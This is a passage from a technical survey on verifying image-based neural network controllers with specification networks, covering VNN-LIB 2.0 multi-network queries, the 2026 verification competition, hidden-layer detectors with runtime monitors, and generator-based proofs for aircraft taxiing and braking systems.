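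Roy and colleagues don't discuss what this means for a detector and a controller, but it follows from their rules. Suppose the detector reads a camera's brightness values directly, as 8-bit whole numbers from 0 to 255, while the controller reads them as float32 numbers from 0 to 1. The natural link between them is

255 × (controller's pixel) = detector's pixel,

but the left side is a float32 number and the right side an 8-bit integer, so the query is invalid. The same problem can arise with isomorphic-to. The rule for that keyword allows the two networks to have different number types, which suits a compressed version that computes with small integers. If the compressed network also reads integers, however, no assertion can tie its input to the original's.

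One solution is to declare a third network, a converter, that turns the 8-bit picture into float32 numbers between 0 and 1. Equalities link its input to the detector's input and its output to the controller's input, so both sides of each equality have the same type. The controller and detector files stay unchanged. The same method works for resizing and cropping, with the raw picture as the converter's input. The solver must support multiple networks and the converter's operations, and the converter must match the preprocessing code that runs in the car.

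### What real-valued queries give up

The query above avoids the type problem by using *real* everywhere. Roy and colleagues added this type so that the standard would include the many solvers that reason about real numbers. Anyone who writes *real* in a query explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the running program. If one type in the query is real, all of them must be, so the query can't allow this for the detector alone.

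In the small example, the concession does not change the result. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Since x2 is not negative, the rounded sum of x1 and x2 is at least x1. After both networks subtract 0.5 and round again, f is still at least g, so the property also holds for the rounded calculation, even though it has no margin. There is no such guarantee for larger networks, as the networks built by Szász and colleagues showed.

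A real-valued query also lets whole-number variables take fractional values. The 8-bit picture and the float32 picture can now be linked, but the solver may return a brightness of 127.5, which the camera never produces. An UNSAT answer still covers every picture the camera can produce, because the solver has searched a larger set that includes them all, but it does not account for rounding inside the networks. Excluding the fractions would require listing all 256 permitted values in an "or" for every pixel, which is impractical for all but the smallest pictures.

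### Several networks in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition was the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track came with properties in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Version 1.0 allows only one network, so none of these benchmarks can have depended on declaring more than one.

Four benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, each with 50 queries and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include them in the regular track, so they went into the extended one, where six of the thirteen tools scored any points. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of them, but judging by the names, *isomorphic_acasxu* compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same graph and different weights, and *monotonic_acasxu* compares two runs of one network.

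On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples. PyRAT found 40 proofs, Vibecheck found 34 proofs and 4 counterexamples, and CORA found 28 proofs and 4 counterexamples. No other tool solved any of them.

If the networks are the usual size, each query contains about 600 ReLUs, almost three times as many as the largest query in Xie and colleagues' experiments. This is clear progress, since their only proofs on real data probably held because the detector never fired. The difficulty of the 2026 queries also depends on the input ranges, and two versions of one network are likely easier to compare than a controller and an unrelated detector.

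The monotonic benchmark gives less evidence because all 50 of its properties were false. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV and α,β-CROWN found all the counterexamples, and CORA found 47. These tools can therefore read such queries, but the results barely test whether they can prove that such a property holds.

The other two benchmarks appear to test different features of the language, with a single network each. One concerns adaptive cruise control with non-linear constraints, and its results are contradictory. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51 and there were only 50 queries, at least one query must have received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because the tolerance rule described earlier can award points for both on the same query.

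### Benchmarks with several networks in one file

The regular track also tested combinations of networks, but the benchmark designers had merged the networks beforehand. The table compares five of these benchmarks with the two that probably use separate declarations. Each result gives the number of proofs, then counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Networks in each query | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
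|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | image generator and discriminator, merged | 21 | 8 / 12 | 8 / 12 | 8 / 11 |
| LinearizeNN | image generator and aircraft controller, merged | 60 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 |
| dist_shift | image generator and digit classifier, merged | 72 | 64 / 8 | 64 / 8 | 64 / 8 |
| cersyve | controller, safety certificate and model of the system, merged | 12 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
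| LSNC-ReLU | controller, Lyapunov function and model of a drone, merged | 80 | 68 / 12 | 68 / 12 | 0 / 8 |
| isomorphic_acasxu | probably two related networks, separate | 50 | 46 / 4 | 34 / 4 | 40 / 0 |
| monotonic_acasxu | probably two copies of one network, separate | 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |

The cGAN benchmark contains a specification network, although its designers don't call it that. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a car at that distance. The discriminator estimates the car's distance from the picture, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the requested distance. No formula over pixels could state this condition, so the property uses the discriminator instead.

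The discriminator is a questionable specification network, however, because it is normally trained together with the generator, so the two may share errors. Xie and colleagues recommend instead that the specification network be trained on different data.

The LinearizeNN property compares a controller's output with a linear function of the inputs. Version 1.0 couldn't express this comparison, so the designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network and a layer that computes the linear function there. Version 2.0 can state the comparison in an assertion, so neither addition would be necessary.

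In LSNC-ReLU, the Lyapunov function is the specification network, as in the stability proofs described earlier. A third network approximates how the drone moves, so ReLU is the only non-linear operation in the file. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties. PyRAT proved none, although the file has just 275 parameters by the organisers' count. It proved eight cGAN properties on files with at least 500,000 parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. The cGAN queries cover small ranges around chosen inputs, whereas the Lyapunov condition has to hold throughout a ring-shaped region.

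Most of the merged benchmarks have very few free inputs. The two with road or runway images have four or five, and the two control benchmarks have at most six. The files for *dist_shift* have 792 inputs, but 784 are the pixels of a fixed digit, so only eight are free. A stop-sign query over camera pictures would have thousands of free inputs, and none of these results shows that a solver could handle it.

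We also can't tell from the competition whether merging helps or hurts, because no benchmark encoded the same networks and property both merged and separately. The LSNC-ReLU networks would suit such a test because they are small and their query needs two copies of the Lyapunov function. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027, which would at least make separate declarations available to every benchmark.

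## A highway steering network with a detector on its hidden layer

Leaving the camera picture out of the query is one way to deal with its thousands of free inputs. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a network from the car maker Audi. The network computes the car's next waypoint and its orientation there from camera images. This is called *direct perception* because the network goes straight from the picture to a few numbers that a driving program can use, without first listing lanes and vehicles. Audi's network is a backup for a conventional system that does list them.

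One requirement is that the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. "The road bends right" needs a specification network, just as "a stop sign is visible" did. Cheng and colleagues train one that takes its input from a layer near the checked network's output instead of from the picture. In their diagram, this detector takes five neurons in layer 17 as input.

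### Leaving out the early layers

Let n stand for the list of values in that hidden layer. The early layers compute n from the picture, and the late layers compute the steering output from n. The detector also reads n, so the query can start there:

find values n for which the detector outputs "bends right" and the late layers output "far left".

Here n is the shared input. The whole network may have millions of neurons, but the query contains only the last few layers and a small detector. (The declare-hidden keyword in VNN-LIB 2.0 can also connect a detector to n, but it leaves the early layers in the query.)

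Lemma 1 in the paper states that if no list of real numbers n solves this query, the network is safe on every picture. The proof is that every picture produces some n, so the n from any picture that violated the requirement would solve the query.

Searching all real numbers is wasteful. If the layer ends in ReLUs, for example, its values are never negative, but the solver may still choose negative ones. Lemma 2 therefore restricts the search to a set S that contains the hidden values of every possible picture. If no n in S solves the query, the network is safe. Extra values in S can cause false counterexamples but never a false proof. If S omits values that some picture produces, however, the solver can miss a real violation.

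Bound propagation through the early layers gives a set S that meets this condition, but S may be too large for a proof to succeed. When every pixel can vary freely, Cheng and colleagues also always get unrealistic counterexamples, much like the noise images in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

Counterexamples are also harder to check when the query starts at a hidden layer. The solver returns values for that layer's neurons, and someone has to find an image that produces them to show that the network fails.

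### A set built from highway pictures

The alternative is to build the set from data. Cheng and colleagues ran the network on training pictures from a section of the German A9 motorway, taken in different weather and from different lanes. They recorded each neuron's smallest and largest value, and the solver searched only within these ranges.

The hidden values of a new picture may fall outside the recorded ranges, so Lemma 2 no longer applies. The proof now shows only that the network does not steer far left if the hidden values lie in the recorded set and the detector outputs "bends right". The car has to check the first condition while driving, so a *runtime monitor* compares the hidden values with the recorded limits. If one falls outside, the proof doesn't cover that picture and the monitor gives a warning. This check takes little computation because the network already computes the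 hidden values.

Ranges for single neurons were often too loose for a useful proof, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. A layer with two neurons shows why this helps. Suppose four training pictures give these values for n1 and n2:

(0, 0.1), (0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6).

The detector reports a right bend when n1 ≥ 0.5. The steering output is 2·n2 − n1, where negative numbers mean left and anything below −0.3 is far left. The recorded ranges are 0 to 0.6 for n1 and 0.1 to 0.7 for n2. These ranges allow n1 = 0.6 and n2 = 0.1, which gives a steering output of −0.4, so the proof fails.

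In the training data, however, n2 − n1 always lies between 0 and 0.2. If the query includes these limits, n2 is at least as large as n1, and therefore at least 0.5 when the detector fires. The steering output equals n2 + (n2 − n1), so it is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

The monitor must then check the difference too. If it checked only the two ranges, a picture with hidden values (0.6, 0.1) would cause no warning, and the car would steer far left despite the proof. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out for monitors in general that each neuron's value can be normal while the combination is not.

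The order of neurons in a fully connected layer has no meaning, so which ones count as neighbours is arbitrary. Recording the differences between all pairs would give a tighter set, but a layer with 500 neurons has almost 125,000 pairs.

A tighter set makes the proof easier and the warnings more frequent. Suppose the layer has 100 neurons and the ranges come from 10,000 independent pictures. The chance that another picture of the same kind exceeds a given neuron's recorded maximum is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance that it falls below the minimum is the same. Across all 100 neurons, up to 2% of ordinary pictures could therefore cause a warning. At ten pictures per second, a 2% rate would mean one warning every five seconds on average. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often their monitor would warn.

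Cheng (2019) changes the training instead in a companion paper, *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*. If training succeeds completely, the output is within a set tolerance of the correct answer whenever the hidden values are close enough to those of some training picture. This replaces one large box around all the data with a small box around each picture.

### What the solver proved

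The late layers of Audi's network contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each value by a constant and adds another, so it is linear. Cheng and colleagues could therefore write the whole query as a MILP with these constraints:

- the recorded limits on n and on the differences between neighbours;
- the equations of the late layers and the detector;
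- the condition that the detector outputs "bends right";
- the forbidden steering outputs, as linear inequalities joined by "and".

They proved that, under the monitored condition, the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road.

They suspect that the second proof failed because of a limitation in the network. This is possible, but the recorded set may also contain combinations of hidden values that no picture produces, or the detector may fire on bends so slight that driving almost straight is correct. The far-left property is less sensitive to such inaccuracies because steering far left is a long way from the correct answer. The paper gives neither the size of the encoded part nor any solving times, so it shows that the method can work on an industrial network but not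 how far it scales.

Some detectors could not be trained. The detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes gave almost random answers. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the *information bottleneck* theory, according to which a network that reduces a large input to a few numbers gradually discards whatever is irrelevant to those numbers. The waypoint apparently depends on the road's course and hardly at all on neighbouring traffic.

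This failure may point to a safety problem. The steering output depends on the picture only through n, so if n is the same with or without a vehicle on the left, the steering is the same too. The network can't meet a requirement such as "don't move left when a vehicle is there" in that case, unless it also doesn't move left when the lane is free. Cheng and colleagues expect that collecting more pictures or searching for small changes to existing ones could produce a counterexample. Alternatively, n may contain the information, but the detector was too simple to extract it.

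Moving the detector to an earlier layer would give it more information, but the query would then have to include more of the network.

### The probability of a missed bend

The proof is about pictures on which the detector outputs "bends right". To turn it into a statement about roads, Cheng and colleagues first assume that the detector is right on every training picture and on every other picture as well. No trained detector can be expected to meet this assumption, so they also consider the four possible cases for a randomly drawn picture, with these probabilities:

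| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector outputs "yes" | α | β |
| Detector outputs "no" | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the whole first row, including the false alarms in β. The requirement doesn't apply in the bottom right cell, so the network can't violate it there. The remaining cell has probability γ and contains the pictures where the road bends right and the detector misses it. The proof doesn't cover these pictures, so the requirement holds with a probability of at least 1 − γ.

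Cheng and colleagues add the condition that the network must steer acceptably on every training picture where the detector misses a bend. Engineers can check this by running the network on those pictures. The check finds failures there but doesn't reduce the risk on new pictures.

The guarantee of 1 − γ can be misleading when right bends are rare. Suppose 5% of pictures show a right bend and the detector misses 10% of those. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, but 95% of all pictures meet the requirement because the road doesn't bend right. The proof covers only 90% of the pictures that show a right bend. A detector that never fires would still give a guarantee of 95%, although the proof would cover no right bends. The share of right bends that the detector misses, γ/(α + γ), is therefore more useful.

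Measuring γ requires labelled pictures held out from training. If the detector misses no bend in 3,000 independently drawn pictures, γ is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 3,000 of them provide much less evidence. The bound also holds only for roads like those in the sample. Cheng and colleagues don't report measured values for any of the four probabilities.

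The monitor doesn't correct for missed bends, because the hidden values can be ordinary even when a bend is missed. Zheng and colleagues point out that, in general, a monitor is valid only if the step from neural values to symbolic events, such as "the road bends right", is correct.

### Features shared with the checked network

Unlike the independently trained detectors that Xie and colleagues recommend, this detector gets all its information from the checked network. Suppose low sun hides the lane markings on a bend, and the early layers produce the hidden values of a straight road. The detector then outputs "no", and the late layers steer straight ahead or even left. The proof doesn't cover this picture, and the monitor doesn't warn. The detector is therefore likely to miss bends in the same pictures where the steering is wrong.

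The guarantee of 1 − γ still holds, because it already counts every missed picture as a failure. With an independent detector, the network would probably still steer correctly on most of the missed pictures, so the real failure rate would be well below γ. With shared features, the rate could be close to γ.

Later experiments give an idea of how many errors begin in the early layers. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to examine an image classifier. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. They fitted a linear map from the classifier's hidden values to CLIP's numbers for the same picture, so that they could compare the hidden values with any phrase. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP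 recognised the plane from the picture itself, but the classifier's hidden values, once mapped to CLIP's numbers, matched "ship". A detector on that layer would probably have made the same mistake.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to locate the source of errors. They attribute an error to the early layers if CLIP classifies the picture correctly but gives a different answer for the mapped hidden values. By this test, about 40% of the classifier's ordinary errors and 90% of its errors on adversarially changed pictures came from the early layers. These numbers depend on the map's accuracy and come from one classifier of animals and vehicles, so they may not carry over to steering. If they do, a proof that starts at a late layer leaves out a large share of a steering network's errors.

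Hidden layers can also contain information that is missing from the output. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached small detectors for body parts to the hidden layers of networks that detect pedestrians. They checked the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. Breaches of the rule revealed a substantial share of the networks' detection errors, including cases in which a hidden-layer detector found a body part but the network reported no person. The researchers used the rule to score test pictures and as a monitor, but did not prove anything with a solver.

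### Later proofs and searches

Mangal and colleagues used a solver. One of their rules is that if the classifier outputs "truck", its hidden values must be closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Here the checked network's output is in the "if" part and the concept is in the "then" part.

Closeness here means *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This is not linear, but when two phrases are compared, the length of the mapped hidden vector appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality. The classifier, a ResNet18, has only one linear layer after the hidden layer, which turns 512 values into ten scores. The query therefore contains no ReLUs, and the solver SCIP needed no more than a few seconds for each rule.

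Mangal and colleagues prove that a rule holds for a set of pictures exactly when it holds for the hidden values those pictures produce. Since nobody can write down that set of values for all realistic pictures, they again used ranges taken from data, this time without a monitor. Their rules held only in small regions. Dividing the truck and car pictures into groups with similar neuron patterns reduced the violations, but the three groups in which every rule held each contained only one picture.

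*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns from data which hidden values go with a given output, so nobody has to choose a condition in advance. The tool then uses Marabou to try to prove the resulting rule. The first attempt covers a box around all the pictures that fit the rule, with limits on both the pixels and the hidden values. If that fails, the tool fixes the hidden values to those of one picture, and if that fails too, it also fixes the pixels. The last attempt always succeeds, but it proves the rule only for that picture, so users need to know which attempt produced the proof. The rules are thresholds on individual neurons, so someone still has to work out whether they correspond to anything like "the road bends right".

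More recent projects use hidden-layer concepts without such proofs. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) describes a framework that uses the map to CLIP for testing and monitoring, and a plan to generate test pictures from written requirements. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when the other concepts are erased, or whose erasure changes it when the others are kept.

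Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, search for small changes to a picture that break a rule such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". Linear detectors on the hidden layers test for "red" and "octagonal". A successful search can mean that the classifier missed a stop sign or that the change fooled a detector, so a person has to look at the picture to tell which. They also tested classifiers on traffic signs with a coloured rectangle pasted in for certain classes. A classifier that relies on the rectangle can still appear to obey the rules if the detectors never fire.

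## An aircraft taxiing controller checked through an image generator

An image generator lets the query include the camera picture, which hidden-layer detectors leave out. The generator computes the picture from a few numbers, and these are the only free variables. This helps when a requirement concerns physical position, for example "when the aircraft is left of the centre line, steer right". The checked network reads only pictures, but if a generator produces the picture for any given position, the position becomes a variable in the query. "Left of the centre line" is then a linear constraint, and the query needs no image detector.

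Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.)

### The controller and the generator

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) describe the controller in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. A simulated Cessna moves at 5 metres per second and takes one picture a second with a camera on its right wing. The software crops away the sky and the aircraft's nose and reduces the rest to 8×16 grey pixels. Each of these is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in a 16×16 block, which keeps the thin runway markings visible. From these 128 numbers, a network with only 32 ReLUs estimates the distance p from the centre line, in metres, and the heading error θ,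 the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. In the version that Katz and colleagues checked, a fixed formula turns the two estimates, p̂ and θ̂, into a steering angle in degrees:

φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂.

In the examples below, positive numbers mean left.

The generator comes from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network produces pictures and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Katz and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two *latent variables*, z1 and z2, which account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

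Most verifiers needed a plain ReLU network, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate the original generator. This specification network has four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each, which make up 1,024 of the query's 1,056 ReLUs. It outputs the reduced 8×16 images directly, so the query doesn't have to include the nonlinear step of selecting the brightest pixels.

They also tried training a small generator directly against the discriminator. It mostly drew views from between two dashes, a common failure called *mode collapse*. A proof with that generator would have covered few pictures in which a dash is visible.

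### The combined function and the query

Let G be the generator and C the controller's network. Connecting G's output to C's input gives a function with four inputs and two outputs:

h(p, θ, z1, z2) = C(G(p, θ, z1, z2)) = (p̂, θ̂).

The four inputs are the shared input, and the 128 pixels are intermediate values. Consider the requirement that the aircraft steer right whenever it is at least 5 metres left of the line and points roughly along the runway. The query for a violation is:

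- p lies between 5 and 10, θ between −5 and 5, and z1 and z2 between −0.8 and 0.8;
- (p̂, θ̂) = C(G(p, θ, z1, z2));
- −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂ ≥ 0.

With exact estimates, φ would be at most −1.5 degrees for these states, so the requirement leaves the network some room for error.

This query covers a single moment, but an aircraft leaves the runway over several seconds. Katz and colleagues therefore divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each, which gives 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest φ over all its states and all allowed latent variables. They used a modified version of DeepZ, a bound-propagation method, combined with branch and bound on the inputs, to find each of these values to within 0.0001.

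The equations of motion then give a box of possible next states:

- new p = p + v·Δt·sin θ;
- new θ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ.

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, also 5 metres. Every cell that overlaps the box counts as a possible successor. If no chain of successors leads from a cell to the runway's edge, an aircraft that starts in that cell stays on the runway however long it taxis.

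Katz and colleagues checked two properties. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. They proved this for every starting position on the runway if the heading error is fairly small. In the remaining cells, the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards, so it probably can't turn in time. The second property is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line, the set of states it could be in shrinks to a small region near the centre and stops changing after 16 seconds.

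### Pictures the generator cannot draw

Both proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. For a fixed p and θ, just two numbers vary, so the generator's images form a two-dimensional surface in 128-dimensional space. Nearly every real image lies at least slightly off that surface, and an image with a skid mark or a puddle may lie far from it.

In earlier work, Julian and colleagues used Marabou to find the noise that changes the steering most. With changes of at most 0.028 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a sequence of pictures that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. They used a different steering formula and chose the noise to do harm, so the figures don't carry over exactly. But the result shows that a real picture can be close to a generated one and still mislead the controller.

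The generator must also draw the picture for the *right state*. Take a camera with two pixels, a left one and a right one, and this generator:

- left pixel = ReLU(−p) + z;
- right pixel = ReLU(p) + z.

When the aircraft is left of the line, the line is on its right, so the right pixel is brighter, while z adds the same daylight to both pixels. The controller steers by the left pixel minus the right one. In generated images this difference is −p for every z, so the aircraft always steers towards the line. If glare adds 0.4 to the left pixel when p = 0.3 and z = 0.1, the camera delivers 0.5 and 0.4, and the aircraft steers left, away from the line. The generator can produce this image at p = −0.1 and z = 0.4, where steering left is correct, but not at p = 0.3, so the proof doesn't cover the failure.

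The measure that Katz and colleagues use to judge the generator takes this into account. For a training picture o taken in state s, they compute the distance to the closest picture that the generator can draw for the same state:

d = the minimum of ‖o − G(s, z)‖ over all allowed z.

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. Finding d is another optimisation over a network, so a verifier can solve it too. The *recall* at distance r is the share of training pictures with d ≤ r. In the two-pixel example, the glare picture has d = 0.28, but d would be 0 if the state were ignored.

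Recall clearly separated the two small generators, with the collapsed one much further from the training pictures. The latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1, but near the ends of this range the generator often produced pictures with visible defects. After their first verification results, Katz and colleagues cut the range to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square but hardly affected recall, which supported the change.

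A given recall is harder to interpret in terms of safety. Katz and colleagues point out that turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Noise of 0.028 on every pixel gives a distance of only 0.32, so even a small d doesn't guarantee that the controller reacts correctly. The pictures also came from the training data, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. Recall doesn't penalise unrealistic pictures, but these can only cause false alarms.

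Adding an error variable to each generated pixel, as for rounded inputs, could close part of the gap. The proof would cover every picture whose pixels are all within ε of the corresponding pixels in a generated picture, and new test pictures would show how often that happens. The error variables would add 128 inputs, and the result of Julian and colleagues suggests that the property may fail before ε is large enough to be useful. Coverage would also have to be very high. If 99% of pictures were covered, and misses were independent, all 16 pictures of a 16-second run would be covered only 85% of the time.

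### Several time steps in one query

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two places where the cell method is too loose. One is that it bounds φ separately from the state, which has the same drawback as plain interval bounds. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and its estimates are exact, so that φ = −0.44·θ, and the heading changes by about φ in one second. If θ lies between 0 and 10 degrees, φ lies between −4.4 and 0, and adding the two ranges gives a new heading between −4.4 and 10. The new heading is actually about θ + φ = 0.56·θ, which lies between 0 and 5.6.

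Cai and colleagues avoid this by *composing* the networks with the equations of motion, D. With x for the state, one time step is

x1 = D(x0, C(G(x0, z0))).

The other loose place is the return to whole cells after every step. They reduce this by *unrolling* the loop, which means putting several steps into one graph:

x2 = D(x1, C(G(x1, z1))).

A query about x2 contains two copies of the generator and two of the controller. Its free inputs are the first state and a separate set of latent variables for each step.

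α,β-CROWN could not bound the composed taxiing system. Its first, rough range for φ extended beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum, which can compute the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network, and approximated the equations of motion by linear ones with an error term. In their tests, the original method settled on 661 possible cells near the centre, the one-step composition on 383 and the two-step version on 240. (The original method took 22 seconds of taxiing to settle in their run, not 16.) The accuracy was expensive. The one-step version needed 51 hours of computing and the two-step version 3,955.

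Cai and colleagues' second system is a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance and the speed, and the generator produces 32×32 pictures from the distance and four latent variables. The controller estimates the distance from the picture and chooses the braking force 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues divided the states into 10,000 cells and found failures in 3,463 by simulation.

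The one-step method proved none of the other cells safe, not even those for a car 60 metres away and almost at rest. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, and a car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres per step. If it starts close enough to the cell's edge, it crosses into the next cell. The method then treats every position in that cell as possible, so the car can cross again in the next step. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the method can't rule out that the car has reached the obstacle. Queries covering two steps proved 384 cells safe, and queries covering three steps proved 2,669. Longer queries took too much computation, so 3,868 cells stayed undecided.

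A controller that makes fewer decisions per second was easier to verify, although it brakes slightly worse. Three-step queries left 7.4% of the cells undecided at 10 decisions a second and 3.5% at 5 decisions a second. Cai and colleagues also checked a version with colour pictures and self-attention layers at 10 decisions a second. That check left 7.8% of the cells undecided and took 3,609 GPU-hours.

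### Steering without time steps

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, took the opposite limit, in which the taxiing controller adjusts its steering continuously. There are no steps to unroll, so they replaced the generator and controller near each cell with a linear formula plus an error range:

A·x + b + lowest error ≤ φ ≤ A·x + b + highest error.

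CORA, a tool for differential equations, can then compute where the aircraft may go. With the fixed-frequency method, the share of cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway fell from 90% at one decision per second to 76% at ten and zero at a hundred. The continuous method reached 84%.

However, the 84% depends on the error ranges, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues took from sampled network outputs. To prove the result, a verifier has to confirm the formula for every state and latent variable in each region. For about 80% of the cells, α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute it, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. Some of the remaining ranges were about 5% too narrow. Widening all the ranges by 10% lowered the result to 83% but didn't resolve the undecided queries.

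Verifiers have since improved on this type of query. LinearizeNN, the competition benchmark described earlier, grew out of this study, and three tools solved all 60 of its queries in 2026. Sixty queries is a small sample compared with 16,384 cells, but the 2024 obstacle may no longer be decisive.

### Image models without random latents

The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a range of ±0.8 covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out and uses a generator that draws exactly one 96×96 picture for each state. On four small control problems, this made the computed bounds on how well the system meets its requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Within 800 seconds of computing, the method decided all but 8% of the starting states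 of a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables. For a car with variable brake strength, 56% remained undecided.

These proofs are easier partly because they cover only one picture per state, which leaves out variation such as a cloud or a shadow. Geng and colleagues also train the generator so that its pictures lead the controller to give the same commands as the real ones, with extra weight on pixels that influence the controller. This improves the simulated runs, but it also fits the specification network to the checked network. If the controller wrongly ignores an obstacle in the training pictures, training does little to make the generator draw it.

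In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) restore the variation with latent variables that represent measurable quantities. Their colour model for the braking car has one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range has a clear meaning, and an engineer can exclude low sun with a linear constraint. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the colour GAN that Cai and colleagues used. The verification problem for that GAN at 20 decisions a second didn't fit into the memory of an H100 graphics processor.

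The new model's images scored 0.82 for similarity to real simulator frames, where 1 means identical, and the GAN's images scored 0.49. Some of that gap comes from the test setup, because the new model received the sun's height in each frame while the GAN's latent variables were set to zero.

Akinwande and colleagues also improved the proof method. They first search for failures by sampling, then compute forwards from each cell and backwards from the collision. The table gives the results for the braking car at 20 decisions a second. A cell counts as unsafe if it contains at least one failing state.

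| Image model | Method | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues, 1 step | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues, 2 steps | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues, 3 steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour model with sun height | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

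The grey system took Akinwande and colleagues 1,043 GPU-hours. They compare this with 374 for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues give that number for the easier controller, which makes 10 decisions a second. The backward computation settled 3,774 of the safe cells, while unrolling settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet found out why. In the colour system, they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells.

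The colour result is for a controller that uses convolutional layers instead of the original attention layers. In a comparison limited to 10 GPU-hours, 120 cells were proved safe for the convolutional version and 10 for a full-size attention version. The attention version is much harder to verify, but it estimates distances more than twice as accurately.

The method lets the sun's height change freely between pictures a twentieth of a second apart, which can only make a proof harder. An unrolled query could keep the height constant with one equality per step.

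All these generators learned from simulated pictures, and no theorem connects them to a real camera. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) instead compute how the picture changes with the state, using geometric transformations that a verifier can bound. Their method has no trained generator, so there is no question of what a network failed to learn, but Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes.

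### Adding an image detector

A generator makes detectors unnecessary only for conditions on its own inputs. Suppose the taxiing requirement applies only when the centre line is visible. In a GAN, no latent variable stands for visibility, so the query needs a detector g that reads the generated picture:

- p lies between 5 and 10, θ between −5 and 5, and z1 and z2 between −0.8 and 0.8;
- o = G(p, θ, z1, z2);
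- g's score for "visible" on o is at least its score for "not visible";
- (p̂, θ̂) = C(o) and −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂ ≥ 0.

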